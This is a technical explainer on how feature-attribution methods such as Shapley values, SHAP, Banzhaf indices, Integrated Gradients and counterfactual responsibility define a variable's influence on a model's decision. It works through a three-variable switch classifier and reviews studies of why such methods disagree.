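# Formal measures of how input variables influence a model's decision, and their use in testing explanation methods

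## What a measure of influence or relevance has to decide

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output. A bank's model, for example, might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a decision on a loan. Explanation methods take a model and one of its decisions and give each input a number meant to show how much that input mattered. These numbers are hard to interpret because researchers have defined "mattered" in several incompatible ways, so two correct calculations can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

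A model is a function f of several variables, x1, x2 and so on, which machine-learning papers usually call features. An instance is one setting of the variables, such as one loan applicant's file. The decision being explained is the model's output, the value of f at that instance. The target is the real quantity that the model is meant to predict, such as whether the applicant will repay. A good part of the dispute over definitions comes from confusing the output with the target. A score, or attribution, is the number that an explanation method gives one variable.

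### A classifier with three variables

A model with three binary variables is enough to show the difficulty. Its output is x2 when x1 = 1 and x3 when x1 = 0.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | **0** | **1** | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take the instance (1, 0, 1), where the output is 0. Which variables mattered?

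x2 has an obvious claim, since the output is a copy of it. x1 has a claim too, because it selected x2 over x3, though a reader might reply that a switch only picks the route. x3 looks like a bystander: with x1 at 1, changing x3 alone does nothing. But x3 is also the reason the switch makes any difference here. Had x3 been 0, the output would have been 0 whichever way x1 stood.

The formal definitions give precise but conflicting results for this instance. Some of them also need information that the table lacks. Its eight rows define the function completely, but they don't include a target or show how often each row occurs in practice.

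### Local or global, graded or yes-or-no

The question about (1, 0, 1) is local because it concerns one instance. A global question concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs, and can have a quite different answer. Over the whole table, x2 and x3 have matching roles because each supplies the output in four rows, but at (1, 0, 1) only one of them does.

Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, gives a typical global measure of how much a decision-maker relies on a variable. Vebman replaces the variable's value in each case with the value from another case picked at random, then measures how badly the predictions miss the real decisions. In a study of US Supreme Court Justices interrupting advocates, this makes reliance on gender comparable with reliance on experience, which regression coefficients in different units do not. Vebman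 also notes that a variable may have a large effect on some hypothetical input but matter little for typical ones. Conversely, a variable that decides one loan application in a thousand will have a tiny global score, even though it may be the only variable that matters for that applicant.

Influence, which is a matter of degree, also needs to be distinguished from relevance, which is whether a variable plays any part in the decision at all under a stated definition. Users often turn influence scores into judgments of relevance by keeping only the five highest-scoring variables, or by treating variables that score zero as irrelevant. Neither step is safe without further argument. For example, a variable can score zero because its positive and negative effects cancel.

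### The choices behind every measure

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods all simulate removing variables from a model and turn the effects into scores or a selected set of variables. The methods differ in how they remove variables, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the results. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices.

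The choice people most often make without noticing is whether a measure describes the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) is named for this choice. Suppose a loan model uses only income, in a town where postcode tracks income exactly. Postcode has no influence on the model, because editing it changes no decision, yet in the data it is enough to predict every decision.

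Measures also differ in whether they take the true target into account. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two global quantities: how much the model's predictions vary with a set of variables, and how much those variables improve its performance on the true target. If a model relies on variables that are random noise, its predictions will vary a lot with them, but they won't improve its performance. A suppressor variable has no relation to the target, yet it helps prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

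Defining a measure also requires choosing what replaces a variable that is left out. A function of three variables can't be evaluated on only two, so every removed variable needs a substitute. A value function handles this by assigning a number to each set of known variables, such as the expected output given their values. Fumagalli and colleagues consider a fixed reference value (a baseline), values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining variables, and values drawn only from cases that match those variables.

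In the town where postcode reveals income, the result depends on how a removed input is replaced. Suppose we remove income and keep postcode. If the substitute income comes from a random resident, the model's output no longer depends on the applicant, and the calculation may pair a rich postcode with a low income, a combination that never occurs. If it comes from residents of the same postcode, it matches the original income, and postcode gets credit even though the model ignores it. The choice of substitute therefore determines whether the measure describes the model or the data, possibly without anyone having considered that question.

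The last choice is how to combine a variable's effects across different sets of variables. For f = x1·x2 at the instance (1, 1), with 0 replacing any variable left out, the output is 1 if both variables are present and 0 otherwise. Restoring x1 therefore adds 0 when x2 is absent and 1 when x2 is present, so x1's contribution depends on how the measure combines these two effects.

- Nothing, if one measures its effect when the other variable is absent. Fumagalli and colleagues call this the pure effect.
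- Everything, if one measures its effect when the other is present: taking x1 away drops the output from 1 to 0. This is the full effect.
- One half, if one averages over the two orders in which the variables can arrive. This is a partial effect, and it is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

All of these describe the same function at the same point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same product to show how much the result also depends on the baseline, which supplies the substitute values. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the even split to 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, because x1 then has the same value in the baseline as in the instance.

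### Properties that recur

Arguments for a measure often run through its properties, which have the attraction of being provable. Five come up again and again.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (efficiency) | The scores sum to the output minus a reference output. | For x1·x2 at (1, 1), with reference output 0, the scores sum to 1. |
| Symmetry | Two variables that make the same difference to every set of other variables score the same. | For x1 + x2 at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both score the same. |
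| Null variable | A variable the function ignores scores zero. | For f = x1, the score of x2 is 0. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. | If x1 scores 2 in one model and 4 in another, it scores 3 in their average. |
| Monotonicity (consistency) | If a variable adds at least as much to every set in a second model, it does not score lower there. | At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), x1 scores no lower in 3·x1 + x2 than in 2·x1 + x2. |

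These properties rule out some measures, and completeness by itself excludes both the pure effects of the product (0 and 0) and its full effects (1 and 1). The null-variable property is ambiguous, since Sarpong and Commey list one version for a variable on which the function does not depend and another for a variable that never changes the value function. Postcode in the loan example meets the first condition but, under matched substitution, fails the second. A measure can therefore satisfy the second, game-theoretic version and still give a positive score to a variable the model never uses.

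### How far the methods disagree

These choices matter in practice because explanation methods often disagree on real models. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared several methods on neural networks for language tasks and found that in most cases none of them agreed. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured disagreement more widely, across six methods, four datasets and eight models.

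Two of the six work by altering inputs: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the instance, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The other four use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each variable changes. For each pair of methods Krishna and colleagues computed, among other things, a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the variables in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They treated anything below 0.5 as non-trivial disagreement. (Sarpong and Commey give the result as a median correlation below 0.5, but in the original study 0.5 is this cut-off, not a finding.)

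Agreement between the methods varied widely with the kind of data. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven variables, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants, though some pairs of gradient methods agreed strongly. On news text, LIME's average correlation with the other methods was 0.273 and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when scoring large patches, while two gradient methods scoring single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the disagreements, since the study ran the sampling methods until their scores settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

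Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. Of the 25, 24 thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top variables, their order and their signs instead. In a later study, 14 participants said they met this problem in their daily work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the more recent paper, and 36% had no way to resolve it.

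Later work has mostly concluded that the methods were measuring different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the COMPAS disagreement and attributed it mainly to how the methods measure effects, not to the quality of the explanations. In their simulated data, one variable enters the target as a plain additive term and has an average value of 2. For an instance where it equals 2 and a perfectly fitted model, the variable would get a gradient score of 1 (the rate of change), a gradient-times-input score of 2 (the contribution compared with zero), and a score of 0 from a method that compares it with the average. All three scores are correct, but a ranking based on them could put the variable almost anywhere.

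*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between explanations to interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another, and to statistical dependence between variables. Without either, the explanations it studies coincide. One of its examples contains the term 3·x1·x2, with x2 equally likely to be 1 or −1. For this term, the pure effect of x1 averages to zero, while the full effect is 3·x1·x2. If the data are split by the value of x2, the two measures agree within each half. This is good evidence about measures that work by removing variables, though the paper defines disagreement so that only the substitute for a removed variable and the treatment of interactions can cause it. Its framework does not cover yes-or-no definitions based on sufficient sets.

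Scores also vary for reasons other than the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports that a single method can give conflicting results when its settings change. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictive behaviour can receive substantially different scores. The scores agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as tree-based and linear models. One likely reason is that two models can match on every real case and still differ on the artificial inputs that removing variables creates.

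Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they are right either. In *Feature salience* (2026), most methods gave comparable results on images with watermarks, and the scores depended mainly on how visually prominent the watermark was. Whether the watermark was informative about the class in the training data explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. This is a failure if importance means information about the target, but if it means effect on the model's output, the scores could be accurate.

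### Four positions

Four definitions of influence or relevance have serious defenders. Those who favour Shapley values treat influence as a share of the output, which should be divided fairly among the variables. Others define it as the effect of changing a variable, which depends on what the model would have done with a different input. A third group, which uses formal logic, calls a variable relevant if it belongs to an abductive explanation, a smallest set of variables whose values guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others. A fourth group considers a variable important only if it is statistically associated with the target, however heavily the model uses it.

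## Influence as a share of the output: Shapley values and their relatives

In the early 1950s the American game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a joint profit among the partners who earned it. A partner's contribution depends on who else has already joined, since a salesman adds nothing to a firm that has no product. Shapley's rule therefore averages each partner's contribution over every order in which the partners could have joined. Researchers who treat influence as a share of the output apply this rule to models. Variables replace the partners, a value function replaces the profit, and a variable's score is its share.

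Statisticians used the rule before machine learning researchers did. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace it to work from 1987 and 2001 that divided the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual predictions in 2010. They argued, as quoted in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), that variables with identical influence get equal scores, that a variable without influence scores zero, and that the properties together ensure that any effect on the output is reflected in the scores. The 2023 paper rejects that conclusion and argues that a variable's importance need not match the size of its Shapley value.

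### The formula and its weights

Let N be the set of all n variables, and let v(S) be the value function for a set S of known variables. The Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The second bracket is what i adds when S is already known.

The weight on S is the probability that the variables known before i are exactly those in S, if the variables become known one at a time and all n! orders are equally likely. The members of S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining variables can come after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the weight is the product of these two counts divided by n!. With three variables, each one comes first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and second after a particular other variable with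 probability 1/6.

For the three-variable classifier at (1, 0, 1), we define v(S) as the expected output when the variables in S have their actual values and each of the others is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Known variables | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 0 | 1/4 |
| x3 = 1 | 3/4 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 |

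For example, if only x2 = 0 is known, the output is 0 when x1 = 1 and averages 1/2 when x1 = 0, so the overall average is 1/4. The variables can arrive in six orders, and the order affects how the fall from 1/2 to 0 is divided among them.

| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
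| x2, x3, x1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | −1/4 | −1/2 | +1/4 |
| x3, x2, x1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| **Average** | **−1/4** | **−3/8** | **+1/8** |

The scores sum to −1/2, as completeness requires. x2 gets the largest share, and x1 gets a substantial one even though learning x1 first tells us nothing about the output. x3 gets +1/8, even though changing x3 would not affect this decision. Its score is positive because learning that x3 = 1 while the position of the switch is unknown makes an output of 1 more likely, and this happens in three of the six orders.

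### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: completeness, symmetry, the null-variable property and additivity. Additivity is linearity applied to sums of value functions.

The proof breaks a value function into simple blocks. Each block has a set T and an amount c, and equals c when every variable in T is known and 0 otherwise. Variables outside T never change the block's value, so they score zero. The variables in T are interchangeable, so they all get the same score. Since the scores must sum to c, the axioms force each variable in T to score c divided by the size of T.

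Every value function, after we subtract its starting value, is a sum of such blocks in exactly one way. We find the blocks by starting with single variables and working up to larger sets, recording for each set whatever its smaller subsets don't account for. In the running example, the blocks are −1/4 for x2 alone, +1/4 for x3 alone, −1/4 for x1 and x2 together, and −1/4 for x1 and x3 together. By additivity, each variable's score is the sum of its shares of these blocks. x1 gets half of each pair, or −1/4. x2 gets its own −1/4 and half of a pair, or −3/8, and x3 gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Shapley's formula does have all four properties, which completes the argument.

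*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) places the Shapley value in the overlap of two larger families of rules. Rules in the first family satisfy completeness but can make some orders of arrival more likely than others. Rules in the second treat all variables alike and weight sets only by their size, but need not satisfy completeness.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses the freedom to favour some orders. Its method can use knowledge about where the data came from by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the running example, if x1 always arrives first, the scores are 0, −1/2 and 0, and x2 takes all the credit for the output it supplies. If x1 always arrives last, they are −1/2, −1/4 and +1/4. Averaging over all six orders is a compromise. Whether a switch deserves credit for picking the route therefore depends on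 which orders are counted, and that can't be determined from the classifier's table.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, developed a family of measures meant for reports on automated decisions. Four choices define a measure in this family:

- the quantity of interest, such as one applicant's result or the gap between two groups' approval rates;
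- the intervention, meaning how new values replace the actual ones;
- the way to measure the difference the intervention makes;
- the way to combine a variable's effects across sets.

These choices define what is being measured before anyone chooses an estimator. Datta and colleagues then estimate it by sampling from a dataset, and more samples make the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. This separation is useful because "how influential is gender?" has different answers for a particular woman's application and for the gap between women and men.

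The simplest measure replaces one variable with a random draw from its own distribution, independent of the other variables, and records the change in the quantity of interest. Datta and colleagues illustrate it with a moving company that uses a classifier to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated, and the classifier approves 20% of women. If randomising gender does not change that figure but randomising lifting ability raises it, the classifier is using lifting ability.

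To compare this measure with ordinary measures of association, they trained four types of classifier on two datasets, one of census incomes and one of arrests among young people, with and without gender as an input. Removing gender made little difference to most of the associations. For logistic regression on the income data, the correlation between gender and the classifier's decisions fell only from 0.218 to 0.215. The measured disparate impact of a decision tree even rose, from 0.302 to 0.377. For logistic regression, the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0 on incomes and from 0.135 to 0 on arrests. The experiment shows that measures of association can barely distinguish a classifier that uses gender from one that doesn't. It isn't evidence for the influence measure, because the zeros follow from that measure's definition.

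Changing one variable at a time can miss variables that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, and rejects someone young and poor. Changing either variable alone leaves the rejection in place, so both score zero. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, every variable scored zero when changed alone. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise whole sets of variables and use the Shapley value to combine the results.

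In the running example, randomising one variable at a time and measuring the change in expected output gives scores of −1/2 for x1, −1/2 for x2 and 0 for x3. The Shapley version gives −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, as before. Datta and colleagues apply the value function to the variables they randomise rather than the ones they keep, but this only reverses each order of arrival, so the average over all orders is the same.

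They also produced reports on individuals. One covered a 23-year-old man with capital gains of $14,344, whom a classifier put in the low-income group. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong to that group, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin explained the result. Marital status, relationship and education pushed most strongly towards it. In another case, a classifier trained on the arrest data flagged a Black man born in 1984 who had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, year of birth and gender had the most influence on that result.

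The results also depended on the quantity of interest. In the income data, sex had relatively little influence on individual decisions but one of the largest influences on the gap between men's and women's rates of high-income classification. Marital status had a larger influence on that gap.

### SHAP as a definition

The version most users meet is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP values are defined as the Shapley values of the model's expected output given the known variables, though people often use the name SHAP for the software. If all eight inputs of the running example are equally likely, its SHAP values at (1, 0, 1) are the −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8 already calculated.

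Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each variable present. They show that six existing methods have this form, including LIME and the Shapley version of Quantitative Input Influence. They then require three properties: local accuracy (another name for completeness), consistency (another name for monotonicity), and missingness, which means that a variable absent from the instance scores zero. They conclude that only Shapley values satisfy all three, so any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

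Lundberg and Lee's proof draws on a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, who showed that completeness, symmetry and a strong form of monotonicity uniquely determine the Shapley value without additivity. They wrongly leave symmetry out of their list as redundant. Suppose we always add the variables in the same order and credit each with the change in output when it is added. These scores satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but for x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, whichever variable comes second gets all the credit. Adding symmetry back repairs the theorem, so the error has little practical importance.

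The expected output given the known values is hard to compute, so several estimation methods treat variables as independent. Kumar and colleagues point out that, as a result, KernelSHAP approximates a different value function from the one in the definition when variables are correlated.

### The Banzhaf index and interactions

Political scientists use the Shapley value to measure voting power, which can differ a good deal from the number of votes someone holds. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, comes from the same field. It gives every set the same weight:

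βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The Banzhaf index includes each of the other variables independently with probability one half, instead of adding them in a random order as the Shapley value does. With many variables, nearly all the weight therefore falls on sets containing about half of them, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of set. Datta and colleagues regard the choice between the two as a real modelling choice, and consider the Banzhaf index better suited to cases where the sets of variables with significant effects are large.

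The Banzhaf index keeps symmetry and the null-variable property but not completeness. For a block of k variables, as used in the uniqueness proof, the Shapley value gives each member 1/k of the block's amount, and the Banzhaf index gives each member 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. These fractions are equal for one or two variables and differ for three or more. The running example has no block larger than two, so both methods give the same scores, −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each Shapley score is 1/3 but each Banzhaf score is 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned. For a product of ten variables, each Banzhaf score is 1/512.

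The Banzhaf index handles merged variables better than Shapley values do. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give the example of the word "isn't" in a film review, which one program might treat as a single unit and another might split into "is" and "n't". The Banzhaf scores of the two pieces always add up to the score of the whole, which is not generally true of Shapley scores. If we merge x2 and x3 in the product of three variables, for example, their combined Shapley score falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The Banzhaf guarantee covers only the merged pair, though. The same merger doubles x1's Banzhaf score from 1/4 to 1/2, although x1 itself hasn't changed.

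This can affect how people read a report. Datta and colleagues describe a man with only a preschool education whom their classifier put in the low-income group, and they remark that his education was of little importance to the result. But the dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number, and only occupation pushed more strongly towards that result than the number did.

Patel and colleagues extend the Banzhaf index to sets of variables. For a pair i and j, the Banzhaf interaction index averages the quantity v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) over every set T of the other variables. This quantity is how much more i and j contribute together than separately. In the running example, the index is −1/4 for x1 and x2, −1/4 for x1 and x3, and 0 for x2 and x3. The switch is much easier to see in these numbers than in the individual scores, because x1 interacts with both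 of the variables it switches between, and those two don't interact with each other.

Patel and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only one with symmetry, the merging property, monotonicity and a fixed value for the set of all variables. They argue for monotonicity with the function c·x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the interaction of x1 and x2 should grow with c. The Shapley–Taylor index gives this pair c/3 if it covers interactions between at most two variables, but 0 if it also covers those among three. Their formula for the Banzhaf interaction gives c/2, although the paper prints c. The example isn't conclusive, because zero is a reasonable value for the pair if a separate number already records the three-way interaction.

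Datta and colleagues also discuss the Deegan–Packel index, which considers only minimal winning sets, meaning sets that win but would stop winning if they lost any member. It averages over these sets and splits the credit within each one equally. Suppose a set of variables wins if changing them can change the decision at (1, 0, 1). The minimal winning sets are then x1 alone and x2 alone, so x1 and x2 each score 1/2 and x3 scores 0.

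### Integrated Gradients

For a model with continuous inputs, such as a neural network that classifies images, one can also add up a variable's effect in tiny steps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do this with a method called Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the instance x and gives variable i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

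which is the distance the variable moves times its average gradient along the way. Economists already knew this rule as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to avoid a fault of ordinary gradients. If a function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero. A gradient method therefore gives x no credit there, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their sensitivity axiom rules this out by requiring a nonzero score for a variable whenever the instance and the baseline differ only in that variable and their outputs differ. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry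 and the null-variable property.

To apply the method to the running example, we need a function that is also defined between 0 and 1. The obvious one is F = x1·x2 + (1 − x1)·x3. With a baseline of all zeros, the path to (1, 0, 1) passes through the points (t, 0, t). The gradient for x1 there is x2 − x3 = −t, which averages −1/2. The gradient for x3 is 1 − t, which averages +1/2. The value of x2 doesn't change along the path, so it scores 0. The scores are therefore −1/2, 0 and +1/2, and they sum to 0 because F is 0 at both ends of the path.

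x2, which had the largest share under SHAP, now has none because its actual value is the same as its baseline value. The use of gradients is not the cause, since Shapley values with the same all-zero baseline are also −1/2, 0 and +1/2.

Using gradients also makes Integrated Gradients depend on what the model does between the inputs that can occur. For example, the function x1²·x2 + (1 − x1²)·x3 agrees with F on all eight rows of the table, but its scores are −2/3, 0 and +2/3. This dependence may be acceptable for the brightness of a pixel, but it is a problem for a switch, which has no values between on and off. The method also can't explain decision trees, because it requires gradients and a tree's output changes in jumps.

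Even for continuous inputs, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller number at every point after the baseline on the straight line to the input. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each, because raising either number alone from zero leaves the minimum at zero. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

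Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, relate Integrated Gradients to the baseline version of the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients follows one straight path from the baseline to the instance, while the baseline Shapley value averages over the n! paths that change the n variables one at a time. For sufficiently smooth models, any attribution method that satisfies four axioms must be an average over paths on which no variable reverses direction. The axioms are completeness, linearity, the null-variable property and a rule that no score is negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the instance.

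Further axioms are needed to select the straight path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use symmetry and independence from units. The second means that measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius doesn't change its score. The 2017 paper claimed that weaker assumptions were enough to make the straight path unique, but later researchers found counterexamples.

### Whether axioms for payoffs suit predictions

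Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that would distinguish a faulty explanation method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of altering the data. The axioms can substitute for experimental evidence only if they are right for dividing up a prediction among inputs, as well as for dividing up profits among people.

Completeness is easy to justify when dividing a profit, because all of the money has to go to somebody. That reason doesn't apply to a prediction, which nobody has to receive. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make completeness part of the problem by defining it as apportioning the whole difference from a baseline. That is reasonable for an insurance premium, where a customer may well want to know what led to an extra $200. In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly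 recommend completeness especially where people use the output as a number and not just to pick a label.

Dividing the output into shares can mislead for other purposes. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect importance to be additive when variables interact, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends this concern to correlated variables. For the classifier that approves only people who are old and rich, assigning half the influence to each variable does not show that both conditions are necessary for approval.

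*Feature Importance* also questions why a measure should involve every subset of the variables. Business partners could have formed a smaller firm, but a loan model always receives the whole application, so smaller coalitions of variables exist only because someone has chosen a way to simulate them.

That choice also weakens the null-variable property, as the postcode example showed. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that Shapley's axioms apply to a function of sets, while a model is a function of numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi go further, arguing that the many possible value functions give such different results that they make the uniqueness theorem meaningless. That is too strong, because the theorem still determines how to divide the credit once someone has chosen a value function, although it can't determine which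 one to choose.

Additivity is the most disputed axiom. Datta and colleagues say that it "makes little intuitive sense" for predictions, since multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant would multiply every influence by the same constant. This objection is weak because completeness already forces the total influence to grow by the same factor. By contrast, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps linearity and drops the other familiar axioms. It considers completeness and the null-variable property too restrictive because together they fix the scores of every model that uses only one variable.

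Additivity is well justified when the output is a sum. If a forest averages the outputs of 500 trees, it is natural for the forest's scores to be the average of the trees' scores. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that attribution imposes a linear description on a model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. This argument works when the value function is an expected output, because the expected output of a sum is the sum of the expected outputs. It doesn't work when the value is the probability that a yes-or-no decision changes, which is one of the quantities Datta and colleagues measure, because the probabilities for two models don't add up to the probability for a combined model.

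An example shows what additivity excludes. Suppose that knowing only an applicant's income raises a credit score by 3 points, knowing only their debts raises it by 1, and knowing both raises it by 8. The Shapley value splits the extra 4 points equally, giving 5 to income and 3 to debts. A proportional rule would instead divide all 8 points in proportion to the separate effects, giving 6 to income and 2 to debts. This rule satisfies completeness, symmetry and the null-variable property here, and many people would call it fair, but it fails additivity.

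Young's monotonicity, which Datta and colleagues use in place of additivity, also rules out the proportional rule. It implies that a variable's score depends only on what that variable adds to each set, whereas under the proportional rule income's share also depends on what debts would achieve alone. Both derivations of the Shapley value therefore lead to an equal split of whatever the variables produce only in combination. Nothing in the credit model shows that this split is right, so it is better to treat it as a convention than as a finding about the model.

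Other axioms lead to other measures. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, start from six axioms, including that rotating the data rotates the scores and that random labels produce zero influence on average. Only one family of measures satisfies all six. Its members compare the instance with every other case in a dataset, adding the differences for cases with the same label and subtracting them for cases with the opposite label, with weights that depend on distance. Applied to the eight rows of the running example with equal weights, this gives an influence of 0 for x1, the switch, and −2 for both x2 and x3. The negative signs mean that raising x2 or x3 makes the label 0 less likely. Sliwinski and colleagues doubt that any set of axioms is universally correct.

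## Influence as the effect of changing a variable

SHAP gives x3 a score of +1/8 at (1, 0, 1), although changing x3 would not have altered that decision. Some researchers instead define a variable's influence by whether changing it would have changed the decision, so they would give x3 a score of zero there. This way of thinking about causes goes back at least to David Hume, and it is close to what a rejected loan applicant often wants to know.

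### How often a flip changes the output

For a variable that is either 0 or 1, changing it means flipping it. In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial studied the influence of a variable on a Boolean function, meaning a function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The influence of variable i is the probability that flipping it flips the output, when every input is equally likely:

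Infᵢ(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with xᵢ flipped) ].

In the running example, x1 is decisive in the four rows where x2 and x3 differ. x2 is decisive in the four rows where x1 = 1, and x3 in the four where x1 = 0. All three therefore have a global influence of 1/2. At (1, 0, 1), flipping x1 or x2 changes the output to 1, while flipping x3 leaves it at 0.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) traces this measure to the geneticist Penrose, who applied it to majority votes in 1946. Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the board of Nassau County, New York, over a voting system in which the six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and 58 were needed to win. Any two of the three members with the most votes could win together, but none of them could win with only the other three members. The member with 21 votes therefore had an influence of zero.

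In a vote like this, where an extra yes can never change the result to no, influence and the Banzhaf index are equal. They can differ when the same change to a variable can either raise or lower the output. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, and lowers it when x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. These changes cancel in a signed average, giving 0, but influence counts both.

Influence also depends on how common each input is. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines influence relative to a distribution of inputs, and obtains the Shapley value as the influence under one particular distribution. If x1 were 1 in 90% of cases, independently of the other two variables, x2 would have an influence of 0.9 and x3 an influence of 0.1.

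### When no single change is enough

The function "x1 or x2" outputs 1 at (1, 1), and it still outputs 1 if we flip either variable alone. Changing one variable at a time therefore shows no influence for either, even though the output depends on them, since flipping both changes it to 0. The same thing happened with the young and poor applicant whom the old-and-rich classifier rejected.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same difficulty in an election that one candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. They define a variable's degree of responsibility as

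1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change, leaving the output as it was, to make this variable decisive. If no such changes exist, the responsibility is 0. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1, so these numbers are not shares of anything.

For "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), changing x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1, but the output then depends on x1. The same holds with the variables swapped, so each scores 1/2.

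In the running example, the responsibilities are 1, 1 and 0. The only way to make x3 decisive is to set x1 to 0, but that alone changes the output to 1, which the definition doesn't allow.

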